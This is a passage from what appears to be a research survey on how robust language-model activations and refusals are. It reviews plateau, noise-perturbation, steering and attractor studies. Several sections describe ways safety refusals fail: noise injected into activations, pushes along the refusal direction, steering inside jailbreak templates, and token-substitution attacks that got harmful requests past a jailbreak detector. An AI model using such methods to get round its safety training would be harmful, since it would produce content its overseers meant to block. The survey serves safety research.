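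The Token Constraint Bound has a related weakness, because it also uses a small local gradient as a sign of stability. In the arithmetic example, the gap between the top two logits rose from 3.25 to 11.29, a factor of 3.5, while the bound rose by a factor of about 6,000. If the embeddings involved are equally far apart in both cases, the flip distance grows in proportion to the gap, so most of the increase in the bound reflects saturation of the softmax. A flat region around an activation may still be real and useful. Researchers have looked for these activation plateaus by moving activations a definite distance and watching the output.

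### Contraction

Some systems come with a guarantee that holds for disturbances at every step. Suppose that a model reads text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size state. Suppose also that each update shrinks the difference between any two states to at most γ times its size, with γ below 1, and that a disturbance adds at most δ to the difference at each step. After one step the difference is at most δ, after two it is at most δ + γδ, and however long the text is, it never exceeds

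δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.1. If γ were 1.1, the same disturbances could add up to about 44 after 64 tokens. Contraction also pulls different starting states together, which is the simplest form of the attractor behaviour that other researchers look for in language models. The design of a transformer such as Llama does not guarantee contraction. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a difference between two activations carries forward in full unless the added parts cancel it.

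Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, applies the idea to detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The simplest state space models update a fixed-size state by multiplying it by a matrix A at each step. Thapliyal proves that disturbances stay bounded if the absolute values in every row of A add up to less than 1. They can also stay bounded when a row adds up to 1 or more, contrary to the paper's claim that they then grow without limit. For example, a matrix that doubles the second entry of the state, moves it to the first and erases everything else has a row sum of 2, yet any disturbance vanishes after two steps.

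The guarantee covers a toy classifier with an eight-number state, which Thapliyal trained to recognise toxic online comments. It does not cover the jailbreak detector, a separate network of about 54,000 parameters with non-linear steps that the proof does not handle. It also does not cover the language model, Mamba-130M. The detector uses only Mamba-130M's token embedding table and runs none of its layers, so it has no access to the activations that would produce a reply. Thapliyal states that the formal results apply only to the toy classifier, but elsewhere presents certification as the detector's main advantage.

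The detector did slightly worse than a linear probe, a logistic regression on the average of the prompt's token embeddings. On three collections of harmful requests, the detector's AUROC was 0.993 (JailbreakBench), 0.981 (AdvBench) and 0.947 (HarmBench), while the probe scored 1.0 on all three. The evaluation did not include any model's replies. Despite its high AUROC, the detector flagged 55.7% of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects such as security and medicine at its default threshold. Raising the threshold cut this to 1.0%, and the detector still caught 99.0% of jailbreaks.

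A guarantee for the probe is easy to derive, although Thapliyal argues that the probe, unlike the detector, can't offer one at any radius. The probe's score before conversion to a probability is a weighted sum of the average embedding's entries. If no entry of any token's embedding moves by more than δ, no entry of the average does either, so the score changes by at most δ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Any prompt whose score is further than that from the threshold keeps its label. The probe is therefore easier to certify than the detector, as well as more accurate.

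For the toy classifier, Thapliyal measured the share of correctly labelled comments that had a guarantee at each size of disturbance. A training penalty lowered the largest row sum from 1.091 to 0.999. This raised the certified share from 41% to 59% at a disturbance of 0.0001 per embedding entry, and from 0.3% to 25.7% at 0.001. After 64 tokens, the formula limits the accumulated difference to about 62 times the disturbance with the penalty and about 2,900 times without it, before multiplying by a constant for how strongly inputs affect the state. The penalty helps at this length mostly by preventing growth, since a row sum of 0.999 shrinks differences very slowly. However, the paper's results for the classifier without the penalty are inconsistent. At a disturbance of 0.0001, one experiment certifies 42% of comments at 64 tokens, while another certifies none from 32 tokens on.

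A change of 0.0001 to a word's embedding is smaller than the average effect of one typo, and a change of 0.001 covers only the distance between the closest synonyms. Attackers can make much larger changes by replacing whole words. When Thapliyal changed the embeddings of 20 harmful requests within a small radius, the jailbreak detector still caught all of them. But an automated attack that replaced up to ten tokens with similar ones, using only the detector's scores, got 28 of 30 plainly worded requests past the detector. An attack that used the detector's gradients got all 30 past. Neither attack worked on requests inside a jailbreak template, which Thapliyal attributes to the harmful signal being spread over many more tokens.

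## Experiments that disturb activations and watch the output

Researchers can also test directly how far an activation can move before the output changes. They run a model on a prompt, replace the activation at one layer with an altered version, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the output with the original. This covers only the alterations they try, so it gives no guarantee about others. But it includes the effect of every later layer, which the Token Constraint Bound leaves out, and it works for changes too large for a local approximation.

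Two lines of research use this method, and their results at first seem to conflict. In studies of ordinary text, a model's output hardly changes until an activation has moved a long way. But a study of harmful requests found that random noise leads models to answer many requests they would otherwise refuse.

### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose activations have 768 entries. They took the activation near the start of the network, at the last token of a ten-token text, and turned it in random directions without changing its length. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the activation had turned by about 40°. This flat zone around a real activation is called an activation plateau. When they started from a random vector with the same mean and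 covariance as real activations, the probabilities began to change immediately.

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and the random directions in this experiment had the same uneven spread. Heimersheim and Mendel also tried noise that was equally strong in every direction, and it had much less effect. They found that turning an activation towards another real activation ended the plateau sooner than turning it in a random direction, but Heimersheim has since become less confident in this result. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) introduced a better random baseline, which may explain much of the difference.

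In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations A and B of two prompts and moved from one to the other in 50 steps, using A + α(B − A) with α between 0 and 1. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output stayed close to the first prompt's, jumped near the middle, and then stayed close to the second's. They call the flat parts stable regions. Between "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed steadily, which they interpret as movement within one region.

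They then repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Models with random weights showed almost no jump, and the jump became sharper with more training and in larger models, so plateaus are learned in training rather than produced by the architecture alone. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma, although later experiments measured plateaus in Gemma 2 9B.

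Stable regions are also much larger than polytopes, the smallest pieces into which a network divides its activation space. Units in the feed-forward steps act roughly as gates, and each combination of open and closed gates defines one polytope. Hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B switched as the activations moved from one prompt to a dissimilar one, but the output usually jumped only once. Most switches therefore have little effect on the output, and counting them would not show a developer how close a refusal is to failing.

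Plateaus build up over many layers. In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (2025), Shinkle and Heimersheim moved between pairs of activations in GPT-2 Large and found that each later layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the jump between them. When they held the outputs of the feed-forward steps constant, the plateaus disappeared, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. Fewer layers remain to flatten a disturbance made near the end of the network, so a plateau measured from an early layer may overstate how well the model tolerates a late disturbance.

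One explanation for plateaus starts from superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. A feature here is a property, such as "the text is in French", with its own direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, only 4,096 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so any further features must overlap slightly with existing ones. Each active feature then also produces small values, or interference, along many other features' directions. A model that computes with such features has to suppress interference while preserving the signals from active features. Researchers call this error correction. Random noise also adds a little to many features at once, so the model would suppress it too.

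Plateaus alone don't establish this. A reader of the original GPT-2 post objected that its results could appear in a model without superposition. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tested artificial activations built from directions that a sparse autoencoder had found. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to describe each activation as a sum of a few directions, which researchers often treat as features. If those directions fully accounted for real activations, the artificial ones should have had similar plateaus, but they did not.

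### The plateau-breaking angle

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested a more specific prediction. If a model corrects errors feature by feature, it should respond more strongly to a disturbance along one feature's direction than to an equally large disturbance spread over two.

They turned an activation **a** through an angle α towards a chosen direction while keeping its length constant:

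**a**(α) = cos(α) **a** + sin(α) ‖**a**‖ **u**

Here **u** has length 1 and is perpendicular to **a**. They obtained it by removing the part of the chosen direction that lay along **a** and rescaling the rest. The two terms are perpendicular, with lengths of cos(α)‖**a**‖ and sin(α)‖**a**‖, so by Pythagoras the total length is always ‖**a**‖. At 90° nothing of the original direction remains. If the length were not held constant, a change in the output might come from a longer activation instead of a new direction.

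The main experiments turned activations at layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. They used the last token of each of 30 five-token web texts and took the median. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this movement passes a threshold. To set the threshold for each pair of directions, the experiments measured the largest movement that each direction could produce alone and took half of the smaller value. The angle therefore marks a large internal change, but not necessarily a change in the model's next word.

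The experiment used 33 concept directions, each computed with the difference-of-means method from at least 30 matched pairs of prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" for gender. Ten directions represented natural languages, nine represented programming languages, and the other 14 represented concepts such as sentiment, tense, honesty and refusal. Of the 528 possible pairs of directions, the experiment included only the 318 with little overlap, because making two similar directions perpendicular would distort them.

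### The exponent p

Suppose each of two directions breaks the plateau at 30° on its own. If the model responds only to the total size of a disturbance, an even mixture of the two should also break it at 30°. If each direction has its own threshold, the mixture needs a larger angle, because only about 71% of its length lies along each direction.

The exponent p describes where a model falls between these cases. Let α₁ and α₂ be the breaking angles for the two directions alone, and let φ set the mixture, from 0° (all of the first direction) to 90° (all of the second). Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the breaking angle α at many values of φ and chose the p that best fitted

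(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

This curve is a superellipse. At p = 2 it is a circle, and as p grows it bulges towards a square. For the example with two 30° directions, the formula gives these angles:

| Exponent p | Angle at which an even mixture breaks the plateau |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30.0° |
| 2.3 | 31.5° |
| 3 | 34.1° |
| No upper limit (independent thresholds) | 45.0° |

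If p is 2, the boundary is a circle after the formula divides by each direction's own breaking angle. Its shape doesn't show which two directions the researchers started with, because any other perpendicular pair in the same plane would fit equally well. Before the division, the boundary is an ellipse if one direction is more sensitive than the other. An ellipse has special axes, but no more of them than the space has dimensions. If a model has more features than dimensions and p is 2, its feature directions therefore can't all be special. An exponent above 2 removes this limit.

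The fitted exponents for Gemma 2 9B were as follows.

| Type of direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p |
|---|---|---|
| Concept directions | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder directions | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 |
| Directions chosen to maximise the later change | 2.21 (2.01 to 2.42) | 2.16 |
| Differences between random pairs of texts | 2.05 (2.00 to 2.10) | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94 to 2.12) | 1.97 |
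| Random directions | 2.03 (2.00 to 2.07) | 2.02 |

The bottom three rows are controls. Random directions give a baseline for directions with no meaning. Principal components, the directions in which real activations vary most, test whether high variance alone raises p. The random-difference control is the most demanding. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built it the same way as the concept directions, by averaging 30 differences between real activations, but the paired texts had no concept in common. Its exponent stayed close to 2, so the higher value for concept directions seems to come from the concepts themselves.

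Two further results support this. As the researchers rotated the concept directions towards random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. They also repeated the experiment on Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Aya Expanse 8B and Yi 1.5 9B, and varied the layers, the threshold, the source of the texts and the measure of change. The mean exponent for concept directions was between 2.24 and 2.63 in every case.

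But the effect is small. At p = 2.3, the mixture in the example has to turn only 1.5° further than a single direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true value of p is probably higher, because their concept directions only approximate the model's own features. In a small artificial network whose features they knew exactly, p was between 3 and 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features gave values of 2.3 to 2.6, similar to those in language models. The artificial network has two layers and an unusual activation function, so this result shows only that imperfect directions could explain the low values in language models.

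They also acknowledge other explanations for the plateaus. Real activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the full space, and the model may pull disturbed activations back towards it without treating features separately. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) gives a related account, with basins around natural activations and barriers between them. A high exponent also does not establish that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with the highest p found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

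These experiments did not test whether a model still refuses after its activations are disturbed, which is their main gap for safety. Refusal was one of the 33 concepts, but the results combine it with the others, and the prompts were fragments of web text. The breaking angle is a median over 30 texts, so it describes a direction's usual effect. To find fragile refusals, a developer would need to measure the angle for each request and check it against the model's replies.

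### Random noise and harmful requests

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, did look at replies. They took the first 100 requests from AdvBench and tested 12 open models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. They added random noise to each model one layer at a time, generating a reply to each request for each layer. Another language model, QwQ-32B, judged each of the 43,200 replies as safe or unsafe.

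The noise consisted of a random number for each entry of the activation, shifted and scaled so that the numbers' mean and standard deviation matched the activation's own. Without this scaling, noise reduced Llama 3.1 8B's output to repeated words. An earlier version of the paper, *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), explains that noise was added before every generated token, not just once per reply.

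The table shows the share of requests that received an unsafe reply from each of the nine models trained for chat or reasoning. The "worst layer" is the layer at which noise produced the most unsafe replies. The last column counts a request if noise at any layer produced an unsafe reply.

| Model | Layers | Before noise | Worst layer | Any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 28 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
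| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 28 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 32 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 40 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 80 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 28 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 28 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 32 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 48 | 0.07 | 0.43 | 0.93 |

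The other three models were base models, which had no safety training. Gu and colleagues point out that under noise, the trained models became much more like these base models, and conclude that ordinary tests may overestimate how robust safety training is. Their any-layer figures support this, but the worst-layer figures are less clear. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between the base and trained versions fell from 31 percentage points before noise to 24 at the worst layer. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it grew from 15 to 20. On the any-layer measure, both gaps shrank to 5 or 6 points, largely because all four rates were between 0.80 and 0.98 and so could not differ much.

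### Many chances to fail

The any-layer rate is high partly because each request gets one attempt per layer, which makes 32 attempts for Llama 3.1 8B. If a request had an independent 10% chance of failing at each layer, 97% of requests would fail at least once. A 7.6% chance would be enough to produce the reported rate of 0.92.

The layers are not independent. Gu and colleagues found that a request that failed at one layer often failed at many others, which makes the any-layer rate lower than the formula predicts. Even so, counting a failure at any layer can make a small effect look large. On a set of harmful requests in Arabic, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies to 31.5% of requests before noise and 36.2% with noise at the worst layer, while the any-layer rate was 97%.

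Errors by the judge accumulate in the same way. QwQ-32B agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 replies, a better result than the two alternatives tested, but it is unknown how many of its errors were safe replies judged unsafe. If it wrongly called 5% of safe replies unsafe, independently at each layer, 81% of requests with safe replies at all 32 layers would still register at least one failure. The reported baseline uses only one undisturbed reply per request. Comparing the any-layer rate with 32 undisturbed replies per request, judged in the same way, would show how much noise adds to it.

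The worst-layer rate is easier to interpret, though it has a milder version of the same problem because the researchers picked the layer after seeing the results. Noise still substantially raised this rate for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.18 to 0.42.

The measured rates depend on the random seed, which determines the noise the computer draws. With three different seeds, the worst-layer rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.42, 0.56 and 0.65, while the any-layer rate was 0.92, 0.98 and 0.96. The published comparison between models uses the seed that gave the lowest values for this model. Averages over 100 requests should have varied much less if each request had received independent noise. This suggests that many requests shared the same noise, and that some random directions are much more damaging than others. Gu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about direction, and fixed the seed for their other experiments.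 That makes the results reproducible, but the ranking of models could change under another seed.

### The weakest layer moves

Gu and colleagues found no single layer at which refusals always failed. Such a layer would have given developers one place to monitor or strengthen. In Qwen 2.5 7B, noise was most damaging at layer 24 in the base version and layer 19 in the trained version. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was most damaging at layer 25 in the base version and layer 17 in the trained version. In several models, the damage peaked at more than one layer.

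They then tried to make six models more robust. They collected cases in which noise had turned a safe reply into an unsafe one, and fine-tuned each model to give the original safe reply while noise disturbed the vulnerable layer. To preserve general ability, they averaged the new weights with the old ones. The worst-layer rate on test cases fell from 0.60 to 0.28 for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and from 0.36 to 0.13 for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but only from 0.35 to 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Rates fell across the network, not just at the layers they had trained, and a different layer became the weakest in all six models.

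Gu and colleagues compare this to a game of whack-a-mole, with fragility reappearing elsewhere. But the weakest layer may be hard to locate even without training. In the text, they place it at layer 19 in the untrained Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but their table of training results lists layer 14 before training and layer 19 after. The locations for the untrained base versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B also differ by two or three layers between the two analyses. With 100 requests, a rate near 0.4 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so when several layers are almost equally weak, chance can decide which one has the highest rate. The fall in the rates is therefore better evidence of the training's effect than the movement of the peak.

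The researchers also propose a signal that doesn't need a judge, the negative log-likelihood of the model's original reply. This is the sum of −log(probability) over the reply's tokens. If a refusal begins with three tokens that each have a probability of 0.9, the sum for those tokens is 0.32. If noise lowers each probability to 0.5, the sum rises to 2.08. Noise increased this value across the models they plotted, meaning it made the original reply less likely. To predict failures, though, the increase would have to be larger for refusals that break than for those that hold, and a general rise across prompts does not show that.

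### Comparing the size of the disturbances

The fragility of refusals conflicts less with activation plateaus 40° wide than it seems to, mainly because Gu and colleagues used very large noise.

The added noise has the same mean and standard deviation as the activation. This makes it exactly as long as the activation, because the squared length of a vector with n entries is n times the sum of its squared mean and squared standard deviation. For example, the activation (3, −1, −3, 1) has a mean of 0 and a length of 4.47. The noise vector (1, 3, −1, −3) has the same mean, standard deviation and length, and is perpendicular to the activation. Adding the two gives (4, 2, −4, −2), which points 45° away from the original activation.

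Real activations have thousands of entries, so random noise is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given activation. If the activation's mean is small compared with its standard deviation, adding the noise once turns it by about 45°. A larger mean would make the turn smaller, because the noise would have the same mean. Gu and colleagues call their perturbations minor, but 45° is halfway to perpendicular and slightly beyond the 40° at which GPT-2's output began to change. By the same calculation, noise at 0.10 of the activation's standard deviation, one of the levels in *Aligned but Fragile*, would turn it by only about 6°.

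This comparison is rough because the 40° figure comes from a much smaller model and from noise that, like real activations, was stronger in some directions than others. Gu and colleagues used noise that was equally strong in every direction. Noise of that kind had much less effect on GPT-2, so in that respect their 45° may be a milder disturbance than it sounds.

In other respects, Gu and colleagues' test is harsher. The plateau experiments disturbed one activation at one position and measured the immediate result, whereas Gu and colleagues disturbed the model again before each token. If each disturbance had an independent 2% chance of diverting a refusal, a 20-token refusal would be diverted 33% of the time and a 100-token refusal 87% of the time. The real chances surely vary along a reply, but the disturbances did succeed more often when the researchers allowed longer replies. They also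 disturbed both early and late layers, and a disturbance in a late layer has fewer layers after it to reduce its effect.

The evidence is therefore consistent with plateaus protecting refusals against small disturbances but not large, repeated ones, though it doesn't show that they do, because the plateau studies used ordinary text. Researchers could test this by adding noise to the model's activations on harmful requests, at a layer chosen in advance, and increasing the angle from 5° to 45°. If plateaus protect refusals, the failure rate should stay near its undisturbed level at first and then rise sharply. A steady increase from the smallest angle would suggest that plateaus in ordinary text are a poor guide to refusals.

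### From artificial noise to rewordings and real attacks

A reworded request has its own natural activations and presumably its own plateaus, so the new activation doesn't have to push through the edge of the old plateau. In experiments by Janiak and colleagues, changing a single word could move a prompt to a different stable region ("very" to "in") or apparently leave it in the same one ("mist" to "dust"). The width of a plateau under random noise doesn't show whether a given rewording will move the prompt to a different region. The relevant distance is between the activations of the original and reworded requests, along the path the rewording takes.

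An attacker also chooses a direction, while random noise has only a small part of its length along any one direction. Turning an activation by about 0.9° directly along Llama 3.1 8B's refusal direction would move it as far in that direction as Gu and colleagues' noise typically does.

The effect of a disturbance can also depend on how the prompt is worded. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports tests of steering vectors, which are directions that developers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. On plain harmful requests, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. When the requests were placed inside a jailbreak template, the rate often rose by more than 30 points for some vectors. A refusal that withstands a disturbance when the request is plain may therefore fail under the same disturbance when the request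 is inside a jailbreak template.

A reply can also recover from a disturbance that changed its opening. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) analyses 146 cases in which Llama 3.3 70B went off topic under steering, wrote something like "Wait, that's not right", and returned to the question. This correction unfolds over many tokens, so an experiment that measures only the next token would miss it. These cases involved failures to stay on topic, so whether models recover from a broken refusal in the same way is a separate question.

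Artificial noise more closely resembles the rounding errors that quantization introduces, since neither depends on what a user writes. But Razan and Shivam's comparison showed that even this match is imperfect.

The overlap between layers may be the most useful result for predicting real failures, because it suggests that some requests lead to unsafe replies whichever layer receives the noise. Part of the overlap arises because Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe replies to 18 of the 100 requests even without noise, and these would tend to fail at every layer. If the overlap remains after researchers exclude such requests, they could test whether the requests that fail under noise also fail when a user rewords them.

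## Studies that describe model behaviour as attractors

Some researchers explain why a response holds or fails by calling it an attractor, a state that a process tends to return to after a disturbance. The term comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, in which a rule acts repeatedly on its own output. If refusals were attractors, a developer could in principle measure how large a disturbance each one can withstand.

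### What an attractor is, and how to test for one

The rule that replaces a number x with 1.5x − 0.5x³ has two attractors, 1 and −1, because it leaves them unchanged and moves nearby numbers towards them. Applied repeatedly from a start of 0.2, it gives 0.30, 0.43, 0.61, 0.80, 0.94 and 0.995, and later values get ever closer to 1. From −0.2, it gives the same values with minus signs, which approach −1. The rule also leaves 0 unchanged, but 0 is not an attractor because the rule moves nearby numbers away from it.

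The basin of an attractor is the set of starting points from which the process reaches it. Every number between 0 and 1.73 is in the basin of 1, and the basin boundary at 0 separates it from the basin of −1. A value pushed from 1 down to 0.2 returns to 1, but a value pushed down to −0.2 goes to −1. Researchers who call a basin deep usually mean that leaving it takes a large push.

A convincing study would therefore disturb a state, show that it returns, and measure how large a push stops it from returning. It would also apply the same method to something that should have no basin and show that it finds none. This control matters because clusters are easy to mistake for attractors. Suppose the rule leaves every number unchanged, and we start with 50 numbers near 1 and 50 near −1. The final numbers form two tight groups only because the starting numbers did, and a number moved out of its group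 does not return.

For language models, "attractor" has at least four meanings. Three involve applying a rule repeatedly, and they differ in whether one application is a layer, a generated token or a complete call to the model. The fourth, used in studies that map prompts by how harmful the replies are, involves no repeated rule.

### Across layers

A transformer's layers fit the definition of an attractor only loosely. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 different layers and uses each once per token, so an activation has no long series of repeated steps over which to settle. Finlayson and colleagues instead check whether a few layers move neighbouring activations closer together, which is a more local property.

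Their probe extends the rotation used in the plateau experiments to a full 360°. They keep the activation's length constant, pass every point on the circle through a block of layers, and take two measurements. Norm growth is the length of the output divided by the length of the input. Expansion speed is how far the output moves for each small turn of the input. They call a region a basin if its expansion speed is lower than that of its surroundings.

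They then compared activations from real text with artificial ones. Artificial activations drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real ones were the hardest to tell apart from them. Real activations usually grew a little in length (norm) as they passed through the layers, while the artificial ones shrank at many layers. At the best layer, norm growth alone distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.965 for Qwen 3 8B, 0.983 for Llama and 0.997 for OLMo 3 7B.

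Speed along the path between two activations distinguished real activations from artificial ones, but speed at a single activation did not. Between two real activations, the speed rose to a peak, or barrier, with a low-speed region on each side. Two artificial activations typically shared one low-speed region. In 128 new pairs, barrier height separated real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996, depending on the model.

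This is good evidence of boundaries, and the artificial activations are a demanding control. The evidence that disturbed activations return is weaker, because a region counts as a basin here if its speed is merely lower than that of its surroundings. If a block of layers doubled small distances near real activations and multiplied them by five in between, the probe would find basins even though every small disturbance would grow. In the closest thing to a test of return, artificial activations were inserted partway through the network, and their norm growth gradually came to match that of real ones. They moved towards a normal region of the space, but a broken refusal would have to return specifically to a refusal.

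In some experiments, including those for the main norm-growth profiles, Finlayson and colleagues also removed the context, leaving only the current token and the marker that begins the text. They did this to isolate the feed-forward steps, which earlier work had linked to error correction. The norm-growth profiles looked similar with the full context. But a user who rewords a request or adds a jailbreak template changes the context that these experiments left out.

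The AUROCs measure how well real activations can be distinguished from artificial ones. Every prompt a user types produces real activations, whether or not the model refuses it, so high AUROCs alone are weak evidence about safety.

### The refusal and compliance basins

Finlayson and colleagues also ran a demonstration on refusals, using Llama 3 8B Instruct. They computed a refusal direction for the model and mapped expansion along it at each token of the replies to "Why is the sky blue?" and "How do I poison someone?" Activations from the helpful reply were in one basin, and many of the maps showed a second, shallower basin in the refusal direction. Activations from the refusal were in a deep basin, often with a shallow one on the compliance side.

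They then pushed the activation at the first token of the helpful reply into the refusal basin. The model refused to explain why the sky is blue, and the activations at later tokens, which had not been pushed, also tended to be in the refusal basin.

The refusal may have persisted because each new token depends on the text so far, and a refusal is the natural continuation of a reply that begins with "I can't". This is a simpler explanation than an attractor, although the behaviour looks like one. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by pushing the activation but forcing the model to keep the original first word.

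The demonstration also covers only one harmless and one harmful request, and the push changed the response from an answer to a refusal. A safety signal would have to work in the other direction. Researchers would need to measure which refusals are closest to the barrier, then check that those are the ones that fail.

A larger experiment on languages comes closer to such a check. Adding a fixed vector to activations on English text often makes Llama 3.1 8B continue in Chinese. Finlayson and colleagues predicted that this works best when the vector moves the activation to the point of lowest speed in the neighbouring low-speed region, so they adjusted the vector's strength for each token to reach that point. They compared this with the vector at its original strength and with a single strength tuned on 1,000 other activations. The table shows how often the most likely next token was Chinese,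 and how often it was clearly not Chinese, on 10,000 new tokens from general web text.

| Strength of the push | Chinese | Not Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| One tuned strength | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Adjusted to the basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best possible for each token | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The basin's position therefore helped to predict behaviour on new text. The gain over a tuned strength was small, at 1.6 percentage points fewer failures, which the paper's summary gives as a 19% relative reduction. The experiment did not test whether activations in deeper basins are harder to move.

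### Concept attractors

In *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, Chytas and Singh (2026) conjecture that a model's layers act as contractive maps. On this view, the layers bring the activations for prompts on the same subject closer together until they reach a small region specific to that subject.

Chytas and Singh found that questions about Gandalf and about Mount Doom have activations that are close together by layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B, even though the questions share few words. A plot of 28 prompts about four fictional worlds shows four clusters. When they averaged the activations for one world and converted the average into token scores, the highest-scoring tokens were related to that world. For Harry Potter, they included "Hogwarts" and the pound sign, which did not appear in the prompts.

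They also fitted a single map of the form Mx + t to each concept. Applying the map several times carries the activations at layer 0 roughly to their positions at layer 24. The fitting procedure only allows contractive maps, so the contraction is an assumption of the fit and not direct evidence of an attractor. The matrix M also has almost 17 million entries for activations of this size, which is enough to reproduce the activations for a small set of prompts whether or not the model repeats any operation across layers.

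None of these experiments tested whether an activation returns after being disturbed. One would also expect distances to shrink in any network that sorts prompts by subject. The clusters are clearest at layers ranging from 18 for literature to 27 for natural languages, and in each case later layers keep changing the activations, whereas an attractor in the ordinary sense would hold them in place.

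Chytas and Singh built a filter that blocks a reply if its activation is similar enough to the stored average for a forbidden subject. They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must stop revealing facts about certain fictional authors. In the easiest version, a measure of overlap with the forbidden answers fell from 97.7 to 0.5, with no loss of general ability. In the hardest, it fell only to 19.5, while the best competing method reached 6.9 or lower without losing much ability. These results also don't settle whether the clusters are attractors, because comparing an activation with an average is a standard way to classify that works whenever clusters are far enough apart, with or without attractors.

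### Across generated tokens

Generation is a better candidate for attractors because the model applies the same computation for every token, and each result affects the next. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) uses attractors in generation to explain hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements.

Akarlar sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers. For 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct and at least two hallucinated completions. One of these prompts was "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", which the model completed sometimes with Naypyidaw and sometimes with Yangon, the former capital. The prompt's activations are the same in every run, so the runs diverge only when the sampled tokens differ.

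The main experiment used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. Akarlar patched the last token's activation at one layer, just after the first generated token, and let the model continue. The patches went in both directions, from hallucinated runs into correct ones and from correct runs into hallucinated ones. Each of the 28 layers had 24 trials per direction, three on each of eight prompts.

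| Layer | Correct runs that became hallucinated | Hallucinated runs that became correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (highest corruption rate) | 87.5% | 20.8% |
| 24 (highest recovery rate) | 58.3% | 33.3% |
| Average of all 28 layers | 68.5% | 16.0% |

Akarlar concludes that hallucination is an attractor that is easy to enter and hard to leave. The paper compares the highest rate of corruption into hallucination, 87.5%, with the highest rate of correction out of it, 33.3%. These rates come from different layers, and the highest of 28 values tends to be too high when each is based on only 24 trials. When Akarlar patched layer 20 at the same step again in a later experiment, the corruption rate was 58.3%. Still, the gap between the average corruption and correction rates is too large to be explained by picking the highest values.

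A more serious problem is that the corruption result lacks a control. For recovery, Akarlar reports that the model was correct 10.4% of the time when it answered the same prompts again without a patch, but there is no equivalent figure for corruption. If only 10.4% of fresh answers are correct, up to about 90% are hallucinated. A patch that only made the model start again could therefore produce something close to both averages, even if there were no basin.

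The true baseline for corruption is probably lower than 90%, since a correct run has already produced a first token that points towards the right answer. Akarlar could measure it by continuing the correct runs without a patch, or with a patch from another correct run. Without that measurement, the asymmetry may show only that these eight prompts usually lead the model to hallucinate.

Akarlar also argues that leaving the basin takes sustained intervention, because recovery rose from 12.5% (3 of 24 trials) when the patch covered one step to 33.3% (8 of 24) when it covered four. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in six. Akarlar acknowledges the small samples and the use of a single model, and describes the best-layer results as exploratory.

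Patching in either direction doesn't test for return in the usual sense, because each patch replaces a whole activation with one from another run. To look for a boundary, an experimenter would mix the two activations in varying proportions and see where the outcome changes.

### Across repeated model calls

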